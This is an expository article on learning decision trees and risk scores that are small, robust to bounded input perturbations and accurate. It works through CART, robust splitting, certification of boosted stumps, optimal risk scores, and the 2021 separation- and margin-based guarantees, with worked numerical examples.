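# Decision trees that are small, robust and accurate: what can be proved

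## The three goals and how each is measured

A decision tree classifies an example through a series of yes/no questions about single features, such as "is the age at least 75?". Each answer leads to another question or to a label. Trees are popular in fields such as finance and law because a person can retrace these steps by hand. But a slight change to one input value can send an example down a different path and change its label. The question is whether a learning method can produce trees that are small enough to read, robust to such changes and accurate, and what we must assume about the data to prove it. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) presented what they describe as the first tree-learning algorithm with proofs of all three properties. Their proofs assume that a straight boundary with a margin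 separates the two classes.

### How a tree classifies, and how CART grows one

Each internal node of a tree holds a threshold test, which compares one feature with one number. The topmost internal node is the root, and the end points, which carry the labels, are the leaves.

*The Search for Optimal Robust Classification Trees*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft (Demirören, 2025), gives an example of a tree with a single test. An insurer covers a car crash if the driver's blood alcohol level was at most 0.05, the legal limit, and refuses otherwise. Many crashes involve drivers just above the limit, which makes the tree easy to cheat. A driver at 0.055 who gets the reading down to 0.045 receives cover. Demirören compares this tree with one whose threshold is 0.03, where the same trick fails. However, honest drivers between 0.03 and 0.05 then lose their cover, so the lower threshold is worthwhile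 only if the data contain few of them.

In a tree with more than one test, a small change in one feature can also change which other features matter. Suppose the insurer adds a second level to the 0.05 tree. Below the limit, it pays if the driver's speed was at most 100 km/h; above the limit, it pays only for claims of up to 500 euros. A driver with a reading of 0.051, a speed of 80 km/h and a claim of 4,000 euros gets nothing, because the claim is too large. At 0.049, the same driver is paid in full, because the insurer checks the speed instead of the size of the claim. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that the subtrees to the left and right of the root can be entirely different models, so a small change in the root's feature can swap one for the other.

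The usual way to learn a tree from labelled examples is CART, a greedy method from 1984. At each step it picks the test that splits the examples into two parts that are as pure as possible, then repeats the procedure on each part without ever revisiting a choice. It measures a group's purity by its Gini impurity, the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the share of each class in the group. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) gives an example with 13 points on a line, 7 white and 6 black. The test "x ≤ 10" puts 7 white and 2 black points on one side and the other 4 black points on the other. Weighted by the number of points, the impurity is about 6.5 before the split and 3.1 after it, and no other threshold does better. A new point at or below 10 is then labelled white, with an estimated probability of 7/9.

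Greedy learning does not guarantee the best possible tree, but finding that tree is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. The impurity score depends only on how many points of each class fall on each side of the threshold, not on how close they lie to it, so plain CART does nothing to keep a threshold away from a cluster of examples at 0.051.

### Accuracy and robustness

Let h be the classifier, x an example with d numerical features, and y its true label, either +1 or −1. Accuracy is the probability that h(x) = y for a randomly drawn example. Researchers estimate it by the share of test examples that h classifies correctly.

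Robustness is defined against an adversary who may shift every feature of x at once, each up or down by at most r, called the radius. The points the adversary can reach form a box around x with sides of length 2r. These are the points within ℓ∞ distance r of x, where ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any single feature. The classifier is robust at x with radius r if it gives every point in the box the same label as x. Using one radius for all features makes sense only if they share a scale, so Moshkovitz and colleagues rescaled every feature in their experiments to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.05 is then 5% of each feature's range.

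Robustness alone is cheap. A classifier that calls everything negative is robust everywhere, and useless. The measure that matters is robust accuracy:

Pr[for all x′ within r of x, h(x′) = y]

Robust accuracy is the probability that a random example x receives its correct label at every point of its box. Since x lies in the box, robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, which this literature often calls clean accuracy. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) introduced robust accuracy as "astuteness" in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, using straight-line distance instead of the box. Demirören calls it "adversarial accuracy".

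Wang and colleagues noted that robust accuracy cannot be measured directly without some way to certify that no harmful change exists nearby, and they approximated it by running standard attacks. It is easier to measure for a tree, where we can find every leaf that the example's box can reach and count the example as correct only if all of those leaves carry its label. For example, Demirören's thesis has a positive point at (0.45, 0.5) and a negative point at (0.75, 0.7), with radius 0.1. A tree that splits the first feature at 0.5, with positive on the left, labels both points correctly. But the adversary can move the positive point anywhere from 0.35 to 0.55 on that feature, which includes part of the negative leaf, so robust accuracy is one half. A threshold at 0.6 lies outside both boxes and raises robust accuracy to 1.

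The formula assumes that y remains the right answer throughout the box. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, call this constant-in-the-ball robustness, and contrast it with exact-in-the-ball robustness, under which a changed example must get its true label after the change. The constant version suits falsified or noisy readings, but it is poorly suited to a driver who really did drink less, since that driver deserves a different answer.

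Other research deals with changes to the training data. An adversary adds malicious examples to the training set, and the concern is whether the learning method would then produce a tree that gives a different answer. In the 13-point case, Drews and colleagues ask whether the input 5 would still be classified as white if up to two of the training points had been missing. Checking this by brute force takes 92 trees; for 1,000 points and ten removals, there are about 10²³ possible training sets. Their tool, Antidote, proves such claims without building all the trees. A tree that passes this check may still change its answer at 0.051, because the check covers changes to the training data, not to the input. The 2021 proofs cover only changes to the input.

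### Size, and why it stands in for interpretability

Tree size is the number of internal nodes, each of which is a threshold test. Depth is the number of tests on the longest path from root to leaf. A tree of depth D has at most 2^D − 1 tests, so depth 3 allows 7 and depth 6 allows 63. Some papers define size differently. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022), for example, counts leaves as well as tests. The difference matters little because a tree with s tests always has s + 1 leaves.

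Depth limits the work of checking one answer, while size limits the work of understanding the whole tree. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) draws this distinction before limiting its trees to depth six. Both measures relate to what *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls simulatability, meaning that a person can take in the entire model and work out its output for a given input. A tree with 400 tests is not simulatable, even though each test is simple, because nobody can keep the whole tree in mind.

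Size is only a proxy for interpretability, and the evidence for it is mixed. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), a review of experiments with human readers, describes the findings on model size and interpretability as limited and conflicting. A 2016 study of decision trees found a clear link between complexity and interpretability. In another study, with 100 students, larger models did not reduce understanding and may have improved it. In 1993, medical experts rejected learned rules because they found them too short. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) gives an extreme example, a tree for a mushroom dataset that tests only whether the mushroom is odourless. A reader learns almost nothing from it about how the features work together. Size therefore indicates whether a person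 can work through a model, but it is weak evidence of whether they will learn from it or believe it. It is still convenient for theory, because anyone can count tests and a theorem can bound their number.

Counting tests also assumes that the model itself is the explanation. The alternative, post-hoc explanation, is to train an unreadable model and then run a second procedure to explain its answers. This works for any model, but Moshkovitz and colleagues distrust it because the explanation method adds its own errors, an adversary can fool it, and some methods give much the same output whatever model they are supposed to explain. They therefore consider only models that are readable as they stand.

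The insurer's single test shows that a small tree need not be robust. Hsu and colleagues prove a general version of this on data with yes/no features for rule lists, which are trees that branch to one side only. If every rule tests a single feature, an adversary who flips one feature per example can do damage that grows with the number of positive examples. They conclude that balanced datasets are unlikely to permit a robust model of this kind. This adversary is strong, though, because flipping a yes/no feature moves it across its full range, a far larger change than a nudge of 5%.

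### Risk scores

Some readable models in this field, called risk scores, look more like a form to fill in than a tree. A risk score is a short list of threshold tests, each worth a small whole number of points. The user adds up the points for the tests that an example satisfies. Such scores have existed for nearly a century; an early one was a parole model from 1928. Researchers still devise new ways to learn them, as in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026).

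*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) reproduces CHADS₂, a stroke risk score with points chosen by a panel of experts. Heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of at least 75 and diabetes count one point each, and an earlier stroke or mini-stroke counts two. A 76-year-old with diabetes has 2 points, which corresponds to a risk of 4.0%. If that person has also had a stroke, the total is 4 points and the risk is 8.5%. Ustun and Rudin reserve "risk score" for models that output a probability, and call those that output yes or no "scoring systems". Moshkovitz and colleagues use "risk score" for models that output yes or no based on the sign of the total.

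Their algorithm learned the following score from data on a bank's telephone marketing. The task is to predict whether a client will open an account after the call.

| Test | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value (always counts) | −7 |
| Age at least 75 | 2 |
| Called in the first quarter | 2 |
| Called before | 4 |
| Previous call was successful | 2 |
| Employment variation rate below −1 | 4 |

A client who is 78, has had a successful earlier call from the bank, and meets no other condition gets a total of −7 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 1. This is above zero, so the prediction is yes. If the earlier call had failed, the total would be −1 and the prediction would be no.

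Any risk score can be written as a decision tree in which every node on the same level holds the same test. This one would have five levels and up to 31 internal nodes, compared with six lines in the table, which is why the size of a risk score is its number of terms. If the 78-year-old client were 74, the total would lose two points and every other test would stay the same. Here that changes the total from 1 to −1 and flips the prediction. If the employment rate had also been below −1, the total would have dropped from 5 to 3 and the prediction would have stayed the same. Crossing a threshold in a risk score can't send the client to an unrelated subtree, so the prediction flips only when the lost points outweigh the lead.

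### Separated data

No classifier can be both robust and accurate if examples with opposite labels are too close together. r-separation rules this out by requiring any two examples with different labels to be at least 2r apart in ℓ∞ distance. The factor 2 keeps their boxes of radius r from overlapping. Wang and colleagues had earlier used the same term for a distance of more than r, so a given value of r means different things in the two papers. Demirören's two points differ by 0.3 in the first feature and 0.2 in the second, so their distance is 0.3 and they are r-separated for every r up to 0.15.

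Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that r-separation is also sufficient for a classifier with robust accuracy 1 at radius r to exist. The classifier gives each point the label of the nearer class. A point within r of a positive example is at least r away from every negative one, so, ties aside, it is labeled positive. The theorem doesn't limit how complicated the classifier may be, so it leaves the question of tree size open.

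Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore turn to a stronger condition. Data have margin γ if there is a list of weights w, one per feature, whose absolute values sum to 1, such that y(w·x) ≥ γ for every example. Here w·x is the weighted sum of the features. Positive examples then have a weighted sum of at least γ and negative ones of at most −γ, with a flat boundary at zero between them. A margin of γ implies γ-separation. For any positive example x⁺ and negative example x⁻:

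w·(x⁺ − x⁻) = w·x⁺ − w·x⁻ ≥ γ + γ = 2γ

w·(x⁺ − x⁻) ≤ (sum of |wᵢ|) × (largest difference in any feature) = ℓ∞ distance between x⁺ and x⁻

The distance is therefore at least 2γ. For example, with weights (0.5, 0.5), the positive point (0.6, 0.2) has a weighted sum of 0.4 and the negative point (−0.2, −0.4) has a weighted sum of −0.3. The margin γ is 0.3, so the distance must be at least 0.6, and the actual distance is 0.8.

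Separated data need not have a margin. For example, suppose the positive examples are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the negative ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Examples with opposite labels are 2 apart, so the data are 1-separated. But no weights give a margin, because the weighted sum for one positive example is minus the sum for the other, so they cannot both be above zero.

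## Up to 2020: robust trees without a size guarantee, small models without a robustness guarantee

By 2020 researchers could compute exactly how much an input can change before a tree model's prediction changes, train trees that withstand larger changes, and find the best risk score of a limited size. No method did all three. Moshkovitz and colleagues later compared their own algorithm with two of these methods, one for robust trees and one for small risk scores.

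### Finding the smallest change that flips a label

For a single tree, it is easy to find the smallest change to an example that flips the prediction. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so we can measure the distance from the example to every leaf with the other label and take the shortest. But many tree models used in practice are ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees and predict a label from the sign of the total. A change that lowers one tree's output may raise another's, so we cannot analyze the trees separately.

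Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that for an ensemble it is NP-complete even to decide whether any input gets a positive total. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c" can be set so that every clause holds. They build one small tree per clause, which outputs 1 if the clause holds and minus the number of clauses if it fails. With 13 clauses, a single failure brings the total to at most 12 − 13 = −1, so the total can be positive only if all 13 clauses can hold together.

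Hard in the worst case does not mean hopeless in practice, and they solved real cases with a mixed-integer linear program. This is a problem with a linear cost and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each threshold test gets a variable that is 1 if the changed input passes the test and 0 if it fails. Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the input ends up there. The constraints then do three jobs:

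- They keep tests on the same feature consistent, so an input that is below 1 is also below 2.
- They select exactly one leaf per tree, in agreement with the tests on the path to it.
- They force the sum of the selected leaves' values to have the opposite sign from the original total.

The solver looks for the smallest change that meets all of these constraints. In their toy example, a single tree sends the input (0, 3) to a leaf with value −2. The first feature must rise to 1 to reach a leaf with value 1, and to 2 to reach the nearest leaf on the other side of the root. The smallest change that alters the label therefore has length 1.

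They applied the method to models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s, using 100 test images that every model classified correctly. The boosted trees had a test error of 0.25% and the random forest 0.20%, far below the 1.5% of two linear models. Yet these ensembles were the easiest models to fool by all four measures of the change to an image.

Kantchelian and colleagues then tried to harden the boosted trees. In each training round they added an altered copy of every training image, with at most 28 of its 784 pixels changed. To keep the error acceptable, they had to raise the maximum tree depth from 4 to 6. The new model withstood changes to a few pixels better than any other, but it became easier to fool with small changes spread over many pixels, the kind of change the ℓ∞ radius describes. The exact program could reveal a finished model's weakness, but training on altered examples did not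 remove it. The hardened model also had 1,000 trees, too many for anyone to read.

### Choosing splits by their worst case

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced RobDT, which grows a tree greedily, as CART does, but scores each candidate split threshold after an adversary has moved the examples near it. For a threshold t and radius r, the procedure is as follows.

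1. Set aside the examples whose value lies between t − r and t + r. The adversary can push these to either side. All other examples stay where they are.
2. Assign each of the movable examples to the left or the right so as to make the split as bad as possible.
3. Score the split on that assignment, and choose the feature and threshold with the best worst-case score.

The second step takes the most computation, because k movable examples can be assigned in 2^k ways. Chen and colleagues describe the general problem as NP-hard. For impurity scores, their algorithm uses a shortcut. It picks the assignment that brings the left side's share of the negative examples as close as possible to its share of the positive ones, because a split gives no information about the label when those two shares are equal.

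Consider six points at a node, with radius 0.1:

| Point | Label | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | − | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | − | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| C | − | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| D | + | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| E | + | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| F | + | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Ordinary CART splits feature 1 at 0.49, which separates the classes perfectly and reduces the weighted Gini impurity from 3 to 0. But four points, B, C, D and E, lie within 0.1 of that threshold. The adversary moves B and C to the right and D to the left. The left side then holds one point of each class, A and D, and the right side holds two of each. The impurity is 1 + 2 = 3, the same as before the split, so the split gains nothing in the worst case.

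A split of feature 2 at 0.45 puts A and B on the left and the other four on the right, where C is the only negative. Its impurity is 1.5, higher than that of CART's split, but the adversary cannot increase it because no point lies between 0.35 and 0.55. No other threshold on either feature has a worst case below 1.5, and the robust rule chooses this one. The resulting one-test tree classifies five of the six points correctly, all five robustly, while CART's tree classifies all six correctly but only A and F robustly.

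For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues needed a faster method, so they tried only four assignments of the movable points: leave them where they are, send them all left, send them all right, or swap their sides. On the split at 0.49, these give impurities of 0, 2.4, 2.4 and about 2.7. The true worst case is 3, so checking only these four can underestimate it.

In their tests, the rule made single trees much harder to fool. They used the exact program of Kantchelian and colleagues to find the smallest change that flips each correct answer, then averaged the results. On a breast cancer dataset, this average rose from 0.173 to 0.463, and accuracy stayed at about 94%. On a diabetes dataset, it rose from 0.060 to 0.203, but accuracy fell from 74.7% to 68.8%. The robust and ordinary trees had the same depth in each comparison.

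They also checked whether small trees might be robust without special training. On images of handwritten digits, ordinary boosted trees remained far easier to fool than robustly trained ones, whatever the depth or number of trees. Robustness sometimes required bigger trees. On the breast cancer data, the robust boosted model used depth 8, while the ordinary one used depth 6, because the robust model needed the extra depth to reach a comparable accuracy.

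The rule protects one split at a time, so it gives no guarantee for the whole tree. The best split at the root may leave poor splits further down. Vos and Verwer point out in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) that greedy methods of this kind have no known bound on how far their trees fall short of the best robust tree.

### Exact worst cases for sums of single tests

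The difficulty with ensembles comes from trees that combine several features. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, showed that this difficulty disappears if every tree is a decision stump, which has one threshold test and so depends on one feature. Under the ℓ∞ distance, changing one feature doesn't limit how much the adversary can change the others, so we can find the worst value of each feature separately and add up the results.

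Take a positive example with features (0.50, 0.30), a radius of 0.1, and a model with a starting value of 0.5 and three stumps:

- Add 2 if feature 1 is at least 0.45.
- Subtract 1 if feature 1 is at least 0.55.
- Add 1 if feature 2 is at least 0.25.

The total is 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 3.5. The adversary can move feature 1 anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60. The two stumps on that feature contribute 0 below 0.45, 2 between the thresholds, and 1 from 0.55 upwards, so their worst contribution is 0. Feature 2 can fall below 0.25, so its worst contribution is also 0. The lowest total the adversary can reach is therefore 0.5, which is still positive, so the example is provably robust.

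With T stumps, the calculation mainly involves sorting the thresholds and keeping a running sum, which takes time proportional to T log T for each example. A risk score is also a sum of single tests, so the same calculation gives its exact robustness.

For ensembles of deeper trees, Andriushchenko and Hein compute only a lower bound on the total, by adding up the values of each tree's worst reachable leaf. If this sum is positive, the example is robust. A negative sum is inconclusive, because the worst leaves of different trees may require incompatible inputs. For example, the worst contributions of the three stumps, taken separately, are 0, −1 and 0, which gives a total of −0.5. No input produces this total, because a value of at least 0.55 on feature 1 is also at least 0.45, which adds 2 points.

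They also used these calculations in training. Each new stump minimises the exact worst-case loss of the enlarged ensemble, and each new tree is guaranteed to lower an upper bound on that loss. These guarantees apply to the training data, but the robustness of any given test example can be certified afterwards. The following robust error rates (1 minus robust accuracy) show what was possible in 2019 with boosted trees of depth 4.

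| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary boosted trees | Chen and colleagues | Andriushchenko and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 81.0% | 13.1% | 6.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 55.2% | 40.3% | 35.7% |
| RNA sequences (cod-rna) | 0.025 | 37.6% | 24.2% | 21.3% |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 89.6% | 6.9% | 3.8% |
| Sandal or sneaker | 0.1 | 99.8% | 13.2% | 8.0% |

The bound was tight for the robustly trained models. On the 2s and 6s, the bound on the robust trees' error under attack was 4.1%, and the true value was 3.8%. For ordinary trees, the bound was 100% and the true value was 89.6%. Robust training also reduced the robust error of boosted stumps on the same digits from 99.9% to 9.1%. The thresholds explain part of the gain. Most pixels in these images are close to 0 or 1, and the ordinary trees often split near those values, where a change of 0.3 easily crosses the threshold. Almost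 all of the robust trees' thresholds were between 0.3 and 0.7.

Making the models robust reduced ordinary accuracy on some datasets but not all. Clean error rose from 3.4% to 6.9% on the RNA data but stayed at 0.7% on the breast cancer data. The method does not limit the size of the model, and for the task with all ten digits, Andriushchenko and Hein let individual trees grow to a depth of 30.

### Optimal risk scores

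The work on small models had the opposite gap. People have often built risk scores by fitting an ordinary statistical model and rounding its weights, and if the result performs badly, nobody can tell whether the rounding or the size limit is to blame. Ustun and Rudin instead search directly for the best risk score, which they call RiskSLIM. For an example with features x, label y and total points s(x), their method minimises

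average of log(1 + exp(−y·s(x))) + C × (number of terms with non-zero points)

where the points must be small whole numbers. The first part, the logistic loss, is low when the total has the right sign and is far from zero. An example that is 2 points on the right side of zero costs about 0.13, and one that is 2 points on the wrong side costs about 2.13. The constant C sets the price of a term. If C is 0.01, an extra test is worth including only if it lowers the average loss by more than 0.01.

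Standard solvers are slow on this problem because they must repeatedly use the data to evaluate the loss. A cutting-plane method avoids much of that work. The logistic loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a plane tangent to it never rises above it. The method replaces the loss with a few such planes, solves the easier problem, adds a new plane at the solution, and repeats. This works well when the points can be any numbers. When they must be whole numbers, the method has to fully solve a discrete problem in each round, and the time this takes grows exponentially from round to round, so the method stalls.

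Ustun and Rudin's solver, the lattice cutting plane algorithm (LCPA), adds the planes during a single search. It divides the possible scores into ever smaller groups and uses the planes to calculate the lowest loss that any score in a group could have. If that is higher than the loss of the best score found so far, it discards the group. When no groups remain, the best score found is provably optimal. If the search stops early, the difference between the best score's loss and the lowest loss calculated for the remaining groups limits how much better any other score could be. If a provably optimal score performs poorly, the limits on its size and points are too strict for the task.

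The certificate applies only to the examples as recorded. Ustun and Rudin did not consider robustness, and their objective does not account for small shifts in a value. Moshkovitz and colleagues print the score that LCPA learned from the bank marketing data, which has a starting value of −6 and nine tests. Three of the tests use the three-month Euribor interest rate. In the dataset's units, a rate of at least 200 subtracts 2 points, at least 400 adds 5, and at least 500 adds another 2. Suppose the rate is just under 400 and the only other test that a client meets is the one on the employment variation rate, which adds 5 points. The total is −6 − 2 + 5 = −3, and the prediction is no. If the rate rises to 400, the total becomes 2 and the prediction is yes.

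### The fewest errors a robust classifier can make

Robust accuracy may be low because of the learning method or because the data allow nothing better. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, gave a way to tell these cases apart as part of a method for cleaning training data. They used a graph with one dot per example, in which a line joins two examples if they have opposite labels and are closer than 2r. The boxes of two joined examples overlap, so no classifier can get both robustly right.

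A maximum matching is a largest possible set of lines in which no two share an example. Every classifier, however complicated, makes at least one error on each of these lines, and the errors are all different because the lines share no examples. The size of the matching is therefore a lower limit on the number of errors.

The limit is also attainable. With two classes, Kőnig's theorem implies that if the largest matching has m lines, we can remove some set of m examples and leave no lines. The remaining examples are r-separated, so the nearest-class classifier from Yang and colleagues' work on r-separation classifies them all correctly and robustly, apart from ties at exactly 2r.

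Here is the calculation for five points with a single feature and a radius of 0.1, so that we join opposite labels closer than 0.2:

| Point | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | + | − | + | − | + |
| Value | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The lines are A–B, B–C and C–D, and E stands alone. Choosing B–C first gives a matching of only one line, because both other lines share a point with it. The largest matching is A–B and C–D, so every classifier makes at least two robust errors, and the best possible robust accuracy is 3/5. Removing B and C leaves no lines. A tree with thresholds at 0.3 and 0.65 that labels the middle region negative gets A, D and E robustly right, which reaches the limit. A tree with four tests could label all five points correctly, but A, B, C and D would each lie within 0.1 of a threshold.

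At this radius, a classifier that calls everything positive also scores 3/5, so no trained model could beat it in a robustness test on these points. At a radius of 0.07, the only remaining lines are B–C and C–D. They share C, so the largest matching has size one and the best robust accuracy rises to 4/5. At 0.05, there are no lines and the best robust accuracy is 1. Vos and Verwer use this calculation to choose sensible radii for their experiments and to compare their trees with the best that any model could do.

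Other researchers found the same limit for probability distributions instead of finite samples. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) starts from the same observation about pairs and shows that the best bound of this kind is tight when any classifier is allowed. Dohmatob's *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) computes the adversary's best attack with a matching algorithm.

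For two classes, the matching is quick to compute. With three or more classes, finding the smallest set to remove is NP-hard, although a simple greedy method removes at most twice as many examples as necessary. Data with only yes/no features need extra preparation, because any two different examples are exactly 1 apart under the ℓ∞ distance.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues used the removal step as a defence they call adversarial pruning. It deletes the fewest training examples needed to make the rest r-separated, then trains any classifier on what remains. They compared it with the splitting rule of Chen and colleagues on nine datasets, with both methods set to 0.3. They measured empirical robustness, the average distance from a correctly classified test example to the nearest input that receives the other label. For single decision trees, pruning gave the larger improvement on six datasets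 and robust splitting on three. On a forest cover dataset, pruning multiplied the distance by 4.5 and robust splitting by 2.7. On handwritten 1s and 7s, pruning multiplied it by 1.3 and robust splitting by 4.0.

Pruning was introduced without a proof that the trained classifier would perform well. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proved this for nearest-neighbour classifiers and some related methods, in the limit of infinite training data. The matching does not bound the classifier's size either, because the nearest-class classifier that attains the limit has to store every remaining training example.

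## 2021: what kind of separation in the data allows a small tree

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked how many threshold tests a decision tree needs on r-separated data. If the features have a limited range, this doesn't depend on the number of examples, but it can double with each extra feature. With a margin, the tree needs at most a certain number of tests that doesn't depend on the number of features either, because there is always a single threshold test that does better than guessing.

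### Why the features need a limited range

If features can take arbitrarily large values, there may be no tree of a given size that classifies the data accurately, even when the boundary is straight. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove this with two features and groups of four points along a diagonal. Group i lies around the point (i, −i), for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and ε is a number below 1/2.

| Point in group i | Label |
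|---|---|
| (i, −i + ε) | + |
| (i + ε, −i) | + |
| (i, −i − ε) | − |
| (i − ε, −i) | − |

The two coordinates of a positive point add up to ε, and those of a negative point add up to −ε. The line where the coordinates add up to zero therefore separates the classes, and with weights (0.5, 0.5) the margin is ε/2.

A threshold test can't follow this diagonal line. It compares one feature with one number, so it splits a group only if the number is within ε of that group's centre. Since the centres are 1 apart, each test splits at most one group. Every unsplit group ends up whole in a single leaf, which labels two of its points correctly and two wrongly. A tree with s tests splits at most s groups, and even if it labels those perfectly, it gains only two correct points per group. With n points in total, its accuracy is at most

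1/2 + 2s/n

Moshkovitz and colleagues follow the points down the tree node by node and get 4s/n instead of 2s/n, which leads to the same conclusion. With 1,000 groups, or 4,000 points, a tree with 10 tests is right at most 50.5% of the time and one with 100 tests at most 55%. Adding groups pushes both figures towards 50%.

The margin stays the same as the number of groups grows. With ε = 0.4 it is still 0.2, but the features now reach about 1,000. Dividing everything by 1,000 brings the features back between −1 and 1 but reduces the margin to 0.0002. A margin therefore means little without the range of the features, and the remaining results all assume that every feature lies between −1 and 1.

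### A grid tree for r-separated data

Within this range, r-separated data always have a tree that makes no errors on the training examples. Moshkovitz and colleagues build it from a grid of evenly spaced thresholds on every feature, with a spacing Δ such that r ≤ Δ < 2r. Two examples with different labels differ by at least 2r in some feature, so a threshold on that feature lies between them. A tree that applies all the thresholds therefore never sends examples with different labels to the same leaf.

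To bound the depth, they count the thresholds. Let L be 1/Δ rounded up. The thresholds −LΔ, …, 0, …, LΔ cover the whole range, which makes 2L + 1 per feature. Since Δ is at least r and r is at most 1, L is at most 1/r + 1, which is at most 2/r. The depth is then at most

d(2L + 1) ≤ 3dL ≤ 6d/r

For d = 10 and r = 0.5, this gives a depth of at most 120, but the construction's actual depth is smaller. With Δ = 0.5, it has five thresholds per feature, at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the depth is 50. The thresholds at −1 and 1 are unnecessary, and removing them for each feature reduces the depth to 30.

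Binary search shortens the tree further. Three thresholds divide a feature into four intervals, and two tests are enough to find the right one. The first compares the value with 0, and the second compares it with −0.5 or 0.5. Ten features therefore take 20 tests. In general, the depth falls from 6d/r to about d·log₂(2/r). For d = 10 and r = 0.01, the depth is 80 instead of 6,000.

Binary search reduces the work of classifying one example, but it doesn't make the whole tree easier to read. Four intervals on each of ten features make 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells, and a tree that separates all the cells needs a leaf for each, whatever the order of its tests. The grid is also wasteful on small datasets, because n − 1 tests are always enough to separate n distinct examples. Its advantage is that its size doesn't depend on the number of examples.

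Zero training error doesn't guarantee accuracy on new examples, but Moshkovitz and colleagues note that the tree is accurate on them too if the training set is large enough. With a million cells, the training set may have to be very large, because r-separation alone doesn't determine the label of a cell far from every training example.

### How robust the grid tree is

Moshkovitz and colleagues describe the grid tree as robust at every training example, but they state no radius and no rule for labelling cells that contain no examples. That rule affects how robust the tree is. For example, with a single feature and r = 0.5, a positive example at −0.2 and a negative one at 0.8 leave the cell from 0 to 0.5 empty. If the tree labels that cell negative, an increase of just over 0.2 flips the positive example's label. If the two examples were at −0.01 and 0.99 instead, an increase of 0.01 would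 be enough. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* gives a related example, where the data are r-separated but a histogram classifier, which also labels cell by cell, is not robust everywhere.

A better rule does give a guarantee. Use cells of width r, and give each cell the label of any training example whose box of radius r/2 reaches into it. We need to check that a positive and a negative example never compete for the same cell. If both boxes reached into it, each example would be at most r/2 from the cell in every feature. The cell itself spans r, so the two examples would differ by less than

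r/2 + r + r/2 = 2r

in every feature. (The difference is strictly less because a cell includes its lower edge but not its upper one.) That contradicts r-separation, so no such conflict can occur. An adversary with radius r/2 can move a training example only into cells that carry its label. The grid tree therefore has robust accuracy 1 on the training data at radius r/2. In the example with one feature, the positive point at −0.2 is within 0.25 of the empty cell and the negative point at 0.8 is not, so the cell becomes positive.

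The same argument for cells of width c gives a radius of r − c/2, so finer cells bring the radius closer to r, which the nearest-class classifier of Yang and colleagues achieves. Halving the cell width adds one test per feature to the depth and multiplies the number of cells by 2^d. For d = 10 and r = 0.5, raising the radius from 0.25 to 0.375 increases the depth from 20 to 30 and the number of cells from about a million to about a billion. The proof for training error allows cells almost 2r wide, but at that width the guaranteed radius is close to zero.

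### Parity: separated data that need a huge tree

Moshkovitz and colleagues use the parity function to prove that no construction can avoid exponential size in general. The data are all 2^d points whose features are −1 or 1, and a point is positive if an odd number of its features equal 1. Any two different points are 2 apart in some feature, so the data are 1-separated, which is the largest separation possible for features between −1 and 1. With d = 2, this is the example of four corner points without a margin, but with the labels swapped.

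Changing any one feature of a point changes its label. Suppose the path to a leaf tests fewer than d of the features. Then we can pick an untested feature and pair up the points that reach the leaf so that the two points in each pair differ only in that feature. Each pair has one positive and one negative point, so the leaf misclassifies half of its points whichever label it has. A leaf can do better only if its path tests all d features, so that a single point reaches it.

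Let n₁ be the number of leaves with a single point. The tree labels those n₁ points correctly and half of the rest, so its accuracy is

1/2 + n₁/2^(d+1)

To reach an accuracy of 1/2 + g, a tree needs at least g·2^(d+1) such leaves. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that it has at least g·2^d tests. (They write γ for the gain over guessing g, the same letter they use for the margin.)

With d = 20 there are 1,048,576 points. By their bound, a tree needs at least 10,486 tests to reach 51% accuracy, and counting the leaves directly raises this minimum to 20,971. A tree that labels every point correctly needs 1,048,575 tests. The grid tree with one threshold at 0 on each feature has exactly this many, so no smaller tree can label parity perfectly.

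The lower bound concerns the worst case. Other r-separated data may have small trees. For example, a dataset in which the first feature always equals the label needs only one test. But r-separation alone cannot guarantee a tree much smaller than exponential in d, so a better guarantee needs a stronger assumption.

### With a margin, some single test beats guessing

Parity has no margin once there are two or more features. Each feature agrees with the label on half of the points, so the average of y(w·x) is zero for any w, whereas a margin requires y(w·x) to be at least γ on every point. A margin thus rules out data in which no single feature is informative. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove more generally that if the data have margin γ, then for any weighting of the examples, some threshold test classifies at least 1/2 + γ/2 of the total weight correctly.

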